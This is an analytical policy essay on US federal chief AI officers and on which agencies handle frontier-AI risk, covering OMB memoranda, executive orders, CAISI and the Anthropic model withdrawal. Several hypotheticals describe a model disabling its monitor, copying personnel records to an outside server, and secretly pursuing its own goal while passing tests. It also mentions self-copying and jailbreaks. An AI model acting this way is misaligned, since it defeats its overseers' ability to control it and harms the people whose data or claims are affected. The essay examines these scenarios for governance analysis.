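Ordinary criminal law applies to a stranger who uses a model to carry out an attack. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, which includes a section on criminal actors that sets a priority for the attorney general, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis of the *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Prosecutors can punish an attacker and perhaps deter the next one, but they cannot make the model refuse to help. That depends on the developer's safeguards, or on any rules that require them.

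#### Inside the developer's systems

Now suppose the developer tells the model to repair some software, and the model instead switches off the program that monitors it. M-25-21 does not apply, because no agency is involved and no output has reached the government.

Executive Order 14409 comes closer to addressing risk from the model itself. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump wrote that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations", a concern about what the models can do, whoever owns them. The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before releasing a model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

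Early access would let officials look for a tendency to disobey before the model's public release. But a company can decline the invitation, and a model can misbehave while the developer is still training it or trying it out internally, possibly long before those 30 days begin. M-25-21 will generally not govern any tests officials do run, because they are examining the model, not relying on it.

#### Inside the department's network

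The last situation is the hardest to classify. Suppose the department lets the model search its files to answer email, and the model starts copying personnel records to an outside server, against its instructions. The model is misbehaving as it did at the developer's, but now a federal agency has installed it and given it access to the files.

M-25-21 covers the model because the department uses it, but the department classed the use as routine, so nobody had to carry out the tests and monitoring that might have caught the problem. The use does not seem to qualify as high-impact under the principal-basis test, since no official decided to copy the records or relied on any output to do so. But the department did rely on the model to act on its behalf, and the list of significant effects includes those on sensitive information. A cautious chief AI officer could use that argument to require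 the minimum practices for any model with wide access to an agency's files, though an officer who looked only at the intended use would probably approve the model without them.

Cybersecurity rules cover the rest of the problem. OMB wrote in both memoranda that it was not addressing general issues with federal information systems, and that other officials kept their existing responsibilities. M-25-21 applies only to the part of a system that uses AI. The chief AI officer is responsible for the email assistant, but the people who run and secure the department's computers are responsible for the server and the access controls. This division may not matter much where one person holds both jobs, but elsewhere two officials could each think the other was monitoring the model.

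Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to prioritize the cyber defense of civilian, military and national security federal systems, according to *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order aims to harden federal infrastructure against risks from AI, and treats AI as both an asset and a new means of attack. A well-defended network would limit the damage from a model that didn't follow instructions, regardless of who had installed it.

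The chief AI officer would have no role in this story if either of two small details changed. M-25-21 would not cover the model if the network were a national security system, or if the department had never used the model and it had broken in from outside. In the second case, the department would be the victim of a cyberattack, even if the stolen records were the same.

#### When one defect causes both risks

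The benefits claim can also involve both kinds of risk if the model has learned to pursue a goal of its own and secretly decides claims to serve that goal. The harm to wrongly refused claimants falls under use risk, because the department relied on the model's output, but the cause is a defect that would be just as worrying in a model no agency had ever used.

The minimum practices would help somewhat. If the model refused too many valid claims, monitoring might reveal it, and appeals could correct individual cases. Testing before deployment would help only if the model behaved the same way after deployment, and a model that could tell it was being tested might pass and then behave differently. OMB's rules require the department to look for bad results but do not require anyone to find out why the model produced them.

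The distinction between risk from using AI and risk from the model itself works well for deciding who is responsible when harm comes from only one of the two. It works less well for models that act by themselves, because a fault in the model can cause problems for the agency without anyone there making a decision.

### Where the confusion comes from

#### A phrase with several meanings

People with very different jobs describe their work as "AI risk management". M-24-10 had "Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence" in its title, and shortening that to "AI risk management" drops the limit to agency use. M-21-06 has a principle on risk assessment and management for AI outside government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, develops voluntary risk-management frameworks for everyone.

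Biden's 2023 executive order, whose title refers to the "Development and Use" of AI, brought these two kinds of risk closer together. Someone who reads that the officers manage the risks of AI, and reads elsewhere that those risks include biological weapons, could easily mistake the officers for the people who manage the risk of biological weapons.

Companies also use the title "chief AI officer" for a different job. A federal chief AI officer may spend the week on software for sorting claims, while Alexandr Wang holds the title at Meta, which builds frontier models. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning from Wang that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of machines a thousand times more capable than people.

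#### "Super intelligence"

Trump made matters worse on September 29, 2026, when he ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents (White House, Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). He justified the change by pointing to the most advanced systems, which he said did much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. But the new term covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That includes, for example, a program that predicts which airport will have the longest lines.

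According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order changes the government's term for AI in new documents but leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and other documents as they were. It does not change which technologies the law covers. M-25-21 predates the order and still defines the officers' work, whatever their title.

Agencies' actions since then fit this reading. On November 13, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address. Its programs, contract solicitations and partnerships would "continue uninterrupted", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), and its job is still to get the technology to the armed forces quickly. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the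 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the Pentagon said the mission was unchanged despite the new name.

As the Federal Trade Commission's chief AI officer, Gray (2025) wrote in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-25-21* about promoting responsible internal uses of AI, with plans to modernize the commission's technology and train its workforce. GovCIO Media found the new title of Gray's successor, Marco Peraza, in the commission's "SI compliance plan". M-25-21 requires such plans, so the new one was apparently written under the same rule as Gray's. The outlet also listed an acting chief super intelligence officer at the Department of Health and Human Services and an acting "chief data and super intelligence officer" at NASA, but reported no new duties for either.

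A real change could come later. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That set a deadline of November 28. Congress would have to pass any change to the statutes. In a post that Giella quotes, Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said that from next year Congress will not say "SI" unless it means a frontier language model at or near real superintelligence. If Lieu is right, Congress and the agencies will use "SI" to mean different things.

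The wording is currently inconsistent even within the agencies. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, its program for the AI supply chain, describes the program as an effort on super intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement about super intelligence had "AI" in their descriptions. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey saw a terminology problem for people who run AI governance programs. The wording also makes it harder for the public to find government plans for dealing with superintelligence in the usual sense, because a search of government websites will now return many pages about office software.

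#### One list, two kinds of job

GovCIO Media's roster of "the most prominent leaders at the agency level in charge of AI" is careful but can still give the wrong impression. It lists Jay Clayton first, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Next is Christopher Alvares, the chief AI officer at the Agriculture Department.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton's role is to lead broad discussions of technology and economic policy. Alvares supervises one department's use of AI. M-25-21 does not set up a chain of command from Clayton to the agencies' chief AI officers.

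Officials at the Federal Trade Commission hold both kinds of job. Trump named its chair, Andrew Ferguson, to Clayton's task force, and Peraza, its chief super intelligence officer, oversees the commission's own AI.

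## Why the post was built to govern use

Biden's 2023 order limited chief AI officers to their agencies' own use of AI but did not explain why. The best-supported explanation is that the same order made other officials responsible for the dangers of frontier models. The laws behind OMB's guidance also concerned the government's own AI, and earlier "chief officers" had all been internal managers. Public comments and the politics of 2025 help explain why the post kept this limit.

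### What Congress asked OMB to do

The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OMB 270 days to send every agency head a memorandum on AI. The Act appears in the notes to the U.S. Code under the heading "Guidance for agency use of artificial intelligence". In the memorandum, OMB had to guide agencies' policies on buying and using AI, recommend ways to remove barriers to its use, and identify best practices for dealing with discrimination and other unintended consequences. The Act mentions national security once, as something to protect while removing those barriers.

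The Act also required OMB to identify "the responsibilities of agency officials managing the use of such technology". Congress therefore expected someone at each agency to manage that agency's own AI.

A second law, the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, required the use case inventories. It also required OMB to find a way to make AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data, and it ordered four pilot projects using commercial AI to modernize agencies' systems. Agencies had to plan for risks that mostly concern a customer, such as poor training data, software that did not perform as designed, and tampering.

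Three members spoke in the House debate on the first Act on September 14, 2020, all in favor, and the bill passed on a voice vote, according to the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, cited an estimate that automation could save up to 1.2 billion hours of federal work and $41 billion a year. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who had introduced the bill with the Republican Mark Meadows, spoke of "certain risks", meaning the risks agencies ran when they adopted AI. Nobody mentioned weapons or machines that escape control, which is unsurprising because the debate took place two years before ChatGPT was released.

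OMB issued its memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024, though it was due in September 2021. OMB had to defend its authority even over agencies, after one member of the public doubted that it could order an agency to stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB's published response to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), cited the two Acts and OMB's older power to set policy for government information technology. The response relied partly on a catch-all clause in the second Act, which lets the director address other concerns about "appropriate use". If OMB needed that clause to justify making an agency stop using its own software, it could hardly have used the same laws to govern a private company like OpenAI.

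The statutes explain the limits of OMB's memoranda better than they explain the limits of the post. A president can give an official duties under other laws. In the same order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make developers report on their most powerful models. He gave the job of collecting those reports to the secretary of commerce, though he could have given it to the department's future chief AI officer.

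### The older chief officers

The title "chief AI officer" followed the pattern of earlier agency posts. The Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 gave the largest agencies chief financial officers to manage their accounts. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 gave agencies chief information officers to manage their computing, and the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 gave them chief data officers.

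None of these officers regulates an industry. The Treasury's chief financial officer does not supervise banks, although other Treasury officials do. The Federal Communications Commission's chief information officer runs the commission's computers and does not regulate telephone companies. An official who read in 2023 that each agency was to have a chief AI officer would have expected another internal manager.

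The documents fit this explanation well. In the Advancing American AI Act, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to consult the councils of chief financial, information and data officers. OMB's guidance, from its first draft in November 2023, let agencies give the new title to an existing chief officer. The Trump administration went further in April 2025, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new memoranda said that accountability for AI would "mirror the existing process for using government IT".

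Biden's executive order on AI did give internal managers some responsibility for catastrophic risks. Agencies publish a lot of data, and some of it could help to train a dangerous model. Section 4.7 of the order gave the Chief Data Officer Council 270 days to write guidelines for security reviews of federal data, which would look for anything that could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or autonomous tools for cyberattacks. Agencies then had 180 days to review everything in their data inventories. The order also required the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study AI and biological risks, and the council's chair was to receive a copy of the study.

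The CDO Council is otherwise a typical management body that sets best practices for data across the government. In its review of the year, the CDO Council (2024) reported that it had written initial "AI Security Guidelines" and sent them to OMB for further action. These were probably the guidelines the order required.

The data officers got this work because they already managed the material that posed the danger. The same reasoning would support giving chief AI officers some responsibility for dangerous models their own agencies run, but not putting them in charge of models their agencies have never worked with.

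### How Biden's order divided the work

Biden's order dealt with dangerous models in Section 4, "Ensuring the Safety and Security of AI Technology", and with agencies' own AI in Section 10, "Advancing Federal Government Use of AI". The White House named an official or body for each task and usually set a deadline, counted from the order's date, October 30, 2023.

| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline |
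|---|---|---|
| Require developers to report on their most powerful models | Secretary of commerce | 90 days |
| Evaluate whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Secretary of homeland security | 180 days |
| Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy | 180 days |
| Write guidelines for developers on red-teaming their models | Secretary of commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology | 270 days |
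| Plan and develop tools to test models for weapons and infrastructure threats | Secretary of energy | 270 days |
| Name chief AI officers | Agency heads | 60 days after OMB's guidance, so up to 210 days |

The developers' reports would have given the government much of what it needed to judge frontier risk. A company had to report if it was developing a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. It had to describe its training plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its red-teaming. Until the government issued its own guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include any tests they had run for risks involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models copying themselves.

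Testing models for weapons risks needed specialists. The Energy Department oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it had people who could tell whether a model's advice about a weapon was correct. The Commerce Department had a standards agency. A chief AI officer at the Department of Agriculture or Housing would have had neither, and it would have been wasteful for two dozen large agencies to each build their own testing team.

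Timing also mattered, because agencies might not name their officers until day 210, too late to meet deadlines on day 90 or day 180. The Chief Data Officer Council already existed, so the drafters could give it work immediately. But timing can't be the whole reason. The drafters arranged for stand-ins to take the officers' places on the new AI council, and they could also have given the officers a few frontier-risk duties starting in the summer of 2024.

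The two sections partly overlapped. Section 10 of the order required OMB to consult the secretaries of commerce and homeland security and recommend ways for agencies to have AI tested externally, including red-teaming for generative AI. This gave agencies some of the methods that developers use on frontier models, but the purpose was still to help agencies buy and use AI well.

The division of labor has the most direct evidence of the possible explanations. The drafters listed the dangers of frontier AI, wrote tasks to address them and chose people for those tasks. They had no obvious reason to give every agency a second official for the same work.

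### What the public asked for

OMB published its draft memorandum two days after Biden signed the order. It took comments until December 5, 2023, and received 208 written submissions. Judging by OMB's response, these dealt overwhelmingly with what the government might do to people by using AI.

Some people wanted to ban particular uses, such as predictive policing and systems that claim to recognize emotions. Others worried about the accuracy and fairness of facial recognition, or feared that agencies would label ordinary policing and immigration systems "national security" to escape the rules. Labor groups and others wanted agencies to consult their workers. Businesses' concerns seem to have included trade secrets and the burden of documenting huge training datasets.

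Commenters also addressed the power of chief AI officers inside their agencies. Some thought that officers at law enforcement agencies should have expertise in civil rights. Others thought that officers had too much discretion to waive safeguards, or that no one should hold the post alongside another job for long.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) proposed giving the officers influence over AI outside their agencies by making them responsible for grants that fund it. Several commenters also asked that the safeguards apply to state and local governments that run programs with federal money. OMB replied that federal financial assistance was outside the memorandum's scope, because the two Acts and Biden's order focused on agencies' own use of AI. It only encouraged agencies to consider the safeguards when setting criteria for awarding money.

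OMB's response does not discuss biological weapons, AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure or models that escape control. It uses "dual-use systems" to mean systems that serve both civilian and intelligence agencies, whereas Biden's order used "dual-use foundation model" to mean a model with dangerous abilities. The response's closest reference to frontier models is a passage about pollution from the large amounts of computing power needed to train complex models.

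This silence is weak evidence of what the public feared. OMB had asked eight questions about a draft on agencies' use of AI, and most people answer the questions they are asked. Anyone worried about an AI-assisted epidemic had little reason to raise it in a consultation about benefits software and facial recognition. OMB also summarized the submissions in its own words and could have left out a few it considered irrelevant.

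OMB's answers show what it thought made AI risky. Some people wanted OMB to build the safeguards into the government's existing security approval for cloud services, so that a product could pass once and every agency could use it. OMB refused, giving the example of a program that summarizes text, which would need very different testing for use on news articles than for use on veterans' applications for benefits. In OMB's view, "Risk from the use of AI is heavily context dependent". It also rejected a system of risk tiers like the European Union's, partly because it considered its own approach simpler.

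The same view affected the list of uses that agencies must presume to be risky. When OMB considered adding a use, it asked whether a federal agency was likely to use AI that way and whether the use was specific enough for practical safeguards. Identifying suspects from their faces meets both criteria. The ability to design a virus would probably meet neither, because it is something a model can do rather than something an agency does with the model.

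OMB's approach suited the harms it was trying to prevent. The order directed OMB to draw on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House document, and on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework. Conner (2023), commenting for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, described the draft as putting the *Blueprint*'s principles into effect for the government's own AI. People who start from a wrongly denied benefit or a mistaken arrest have much more reason to ask how an agency used the AI than what else it can do.

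The comments changed some details of the post. OMB required officers to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary, and it moved the deadline for the safeguards from August 1 to December 1, 2024. It did not reconsider the post's limit to agencies' own use of AI. Apart from the requests about federal money, nothing in its response suggests that anyone asked it to.

### Why the rules on use survived 2025

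Trump's revocation of the order affected its two halves very differently. Biden had required developers of AI that posed serious risks to share safety test results with the government before releasing it, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). That requirement depended directly on the order. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements for developers.

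The Commerce Department had been trying to give the duty a firmer legal basis by writing it into federal regulations. Its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to do this, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but the department had not finished it when Biden left office. Eight months later, the rule was still on the bureau's list of planned final rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), but companies do not have to obey a rule until it is final.

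M-24-10 survived the revocation of Biden's order, but it was still vulnerable. Three days later, Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under that order (Federal Register, 2025). OMB could have used the review to abolish the chief AI officers, but it kept them, and statute only partly explains that decision.

The AI in Government Act requires OMB to update its memorandum every two years for ten years, but OMB could have done so while leaving AI to the chief information officers. Some of the legal support for the post is also temporary. The inventory requirement lasts five years and ends around the start of 2028, and the provision on AI contracts expires in December 2027.

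A better explanation for the officers' survival is that both parties wanted agencies to use more AI. The Senate sponsors of the 2020 bill included Rob Portman, a Republican, and Kamala Harris, a Democrat who was vice president when Biden created the post. Later bills also had sponsors from both parties. Democrat Gary Peters and Republican Thom Tillis sponsored the Senate's *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* bill, on how the government buys and uses AI. Sponsors of the House's *Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act* included Republican Nick Langworthy and Democrat Ro Khanna.

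An administration that wants agencies to adopt AI needs someone in each agency to push for it. The White House came close to saying this in April 2025, when it recast the officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The officers still had to reduce the risks of high-impact AI, but the administration kept them mainly because they could promote other uses of AI, and it might not have kept a post devoted only to preventing harm.

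Lack of controversy is a weaker explanation. The administration complained that its predecessor had been "risk-averse" and had imposed unnecessary restrictions, but the disagreement was over how strict the rules should be. Because the rules applied to the government's own staff, a new president could loosen them and keep the structure. A duty to report safety tests falls on private companies, and some people object to regulating those companies at all. Weakening the duty enough to satisfy them would leave very little of it. David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*.

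The government continued its frontier work after January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, created at the Commerce Department as a result of Biden's order, continues as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Revoking Biden's order in 2025 ended the requirements on companies, but much of the government's interest in what their models could do remained. In June 2026 Trump issued an order asking developers for voluntary early access to their models. The order also gave another frontier task, coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities, to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Although Trump had rejected Biden's approach to AI, he divided the work in a similar way.

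Political durability can explain why the post continued to govern use, but not why Biden's drafters built it that way. Nothing in the documents suggests that they were planning for a revocation. If they had been, they would have had more reason to worry about the developers' reports, which a president could end by revoking the order.

### A choice with a gap in it

The drafters may have forgotten to give the officers responsibility for frontier risk. This is plausible because no public document records anyone proposing the idea and rejecting it.

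Several facts count against this explanation. The separation already existed in 2023, because Trump's officials had written one policy for the government's AI and another for everyone else's in 2020. Biden's drafters described the frontier dangers in detail and assigned people to handle them. When a danger involved something internal managers controlled, such as federal data, the drafters gave those managers a role in handling it.

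The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also made the limits of its memorandum's scope clearer between the draft and the final version. The November 2023 draft excluded national security systems and rules for AI outside the agencies. The March 2024 final version also excluded investigating AI companies' products and developing general methods of testing what AI can do. OMB did not explain these additions in its response to comments, but it could hardly have made them without noticing that other officials were working on such tests, so the broad division of work was almost certainly deliberate.

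The drafters seem to have given much less thought to what would happen if an agency installed a dangerous model. Section 10 of the order discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright and directed them to give staff access to it, with appropriate safeguards, at least for experiments and routine tasks. The suggested precautions included staff training, suitable terms of service, cybersecurity, record-keeping and privacy. The section also directed OMB to recommend tests for unsafe or deceptive outputs. But it does not mention models that evade the control of the agency running them, although the order's definition of a dangerous model includes that ability. In October 2023, most officials would have encountered generative AI as a chat window, which could give a bad answer but do little else on an agency's network.

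## Who in the US government holds frontier risk

No single official in the federal government is responsible for frontier risk. Biden's 2023 order divided the work among three departments and the White House science office. That division had changed by December 2026, when a small unit in the Commerce Department was testing models, several security agencies had tasks under a June 2026 executive order, and a White House task force had until February 2027 to work out what the government should do next. Chief AI officers have no known assignment in this work, though some encounter it through their other jobs.

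| Body | Its part in frontier risk | Do chief AI officers have a part? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Tests new models by agreement with their developers | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models" | No |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Directs the cyber defense of civilian agencies; helps to design tests of models | Only if they also run their agency's computing |
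| Treasury Department | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps to design tests of models | No |
| Commerce Department, through export controls | Made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 | No |
| Justice Department | Prosecutes people who use AI to break into computers | No |
| National cyber director, in the White House | Advises on most of the tasks above | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, in the White House | Commissions a study of risks, plans a channel for reporting incidents, follows up a voluntary accord with AI companies | None known |

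### CAISI and its tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closest to what most people would imagine as an AI safety agency. Its staff assess the safety of new models, but only with the developers' consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release, but the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results or include every frontier developer.

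CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

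By August the unit had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Presumably OpenAI finds CAISI's tests useful, or prefers them to something stricter.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the connection could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The evidence for the arrangement is thin, since it comes from two anonymous sources and the White House did not answer specific questions about the unit. But now that CAISI has stopped publishing, outsiders would have trouble noticing if anyone tampered with its findings.

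The same report compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. But CAISI can test an AI model only if the developer agrees to provide access.

Chief AI officers have no role in these tests. M-25-21 does not cover the development of general testing methods, so most of CAISI's work is outside the officers' authority. An officer could still read a CAISI report before the agency buys a model, but this has been harder since CAISI stopped publishing them.

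### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, gave most of the new work on frontier models to security agencies. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety (such as making models act in line with human values) to AI security (such as protecting systems from cyberattacks).

#### Section 2: defending computers

Section 2 of the order covers defending computers against attackers who have advanced AI. Trump gave the Defense Department and the committee that oversees national security systems 30 days to prioritize their own defenses. He gave CISA the same deadline to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help other organizations get cybersecurity tools. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which rarely have large security teams.

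The Treasury is responsible for forming a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify them, and decide which to patch first. Setting priorities matters because AI may find flaws much faster than people can repair them. Trump provided no new money for the clearinghouse, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for it in its 2027 budget.

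#### Section 3: access to frontier models

Section 3 deals with the models themselves. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design a scheme that works roughly as follows:

1. Officials write a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development crosses the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
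4. If the model is a "covered frontier model", the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days come before a model goes to the trusted partners, so they may end well before the public can use the model. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer three days, or none, and still comply with the order.

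The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model, so the scheme would not apply to it. Such a model may be unlikely, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together. But even when a model qualifies, officials only have to develop a test of its cyber capabilities.

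The Commerce Department has a small role. The lead agencies must consult its secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the scheme, but the NSA need not consult the department about whether a particular model is covered. The order does not mention CAISI, so the government's most experienced civilian testers of frontier models have no guaranteed part in its main program for examining them.

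Section 3 ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

#### Sections 4 and 5, and the missing officers

Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. In early November the Justice Department started its own Super Intelligence Task Force to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according to Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. It is separate from the White House's similarly named Super Intelligence Force. Under the usual legal terms in Section 5, nobody can sue the government to enforce the order.

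Chief AI officers and their Council appear nowhere in the five sections. OMB got only two minor tasks. CISA had to consult OMB's director about the directives to civilian agencies, and the director had to look for grant money that could help people develop AI for finding software flaws.

The order may still affect the officers. The chief information officer is usually the one who has to carry out CISA's directives, and at Commerce and Labor that person is also the chief AI officer. The order also tells CISA to help agencies get access to covered frontier models, where appropriate, for their own defense. If a civilian agency accepted, M-25-21 would generally apply to its use of the model, and the chief AI officer would have to add the model to the inventory. The officer would then be responsible for how the agency used one of the most dangerous models, but would have had no say in whether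 it was safe to release.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. The general public lost access too, presumably because a company cannot easily check every user's nationality.

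Export rules are an awkward tool for this purpose. They restrict who may receive sensitive technology, and they treat giving it to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objected that access to a model gives only potential access to outputs that do not exist yet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access does not count as releasing technology. The Commerce Department could in principle have put the model itself on its list of controlled items. But a Biden-era rule was to create the category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Trump's officials rescinded that rule in May 2025.

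The legal weakness may not have mattered much in practice. A company that challenged such an order in court would have to keep its best product off the market while waiting for a ruling, and this order lasted only 19 days.

People also disagree about the motive for the withdrawal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributed it to security fears. A critic quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not very frightened of the model and were punishing Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration for almost a year over safeguards on military use of its models. Both motives could have played a part, but the government had not published a test that the models failed, so nobody outside it can tell how much each mattered.

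OpenAI then confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI cooperated but said it did not think this should become "the long-term default".

### Is this licensing?

The administration finalized its voluntary AI safety tests at the start of August. The tests measure models' ability to hack, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), and a White House official who confirmed them did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The testing framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner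 was still asking which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, which has its own institute for testing models.

In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Conner called the result a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, described the framework as voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, which comes from a different political tradition, had made much the same argument in June.

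The argument is persuasive about incentives. The order lets a developer decline to share a model, but the developer has seen the government force one competitor to withdraw its models and persuade another to limit a release. A cautious company will therefore ask for approval despite the assurances in Section 3.

In June, the government demonstrated something closer to an unwritten veto than a licensing system, and it might or might not use that veto again. An applicant for a license normally knows the criteria, receives a decision and can appeal, but developers of frontier models cannot count on any of these. The same critic in Transformer considered the government's approach the worst form of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact, but agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Axios called it a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case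 interventions without clear rules.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump named four officials to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who told agencies in a hiring memo that résumé screening is often not high-impact. They report to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

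The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its members have some in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can act against companies that deceive consumers.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

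#### The study

The task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will evaluate risk in three areas, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use applications", meaning those with both peaceful and harmful purposes
- "model control and accountability"

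These areas closely match the three dangers in Biden's 2023 order. The study is broader than Executive Order 14409, whose tests cover only the first area. But it has the least practical effect of anything the administration has started, because advisers can only recommend tests or rules, not impose them.

#### The reporting channel and the accord

Michael is responsible for building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the four leaders had already told the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Stan does not report any penalty for a company that ignores the leaders' warning.

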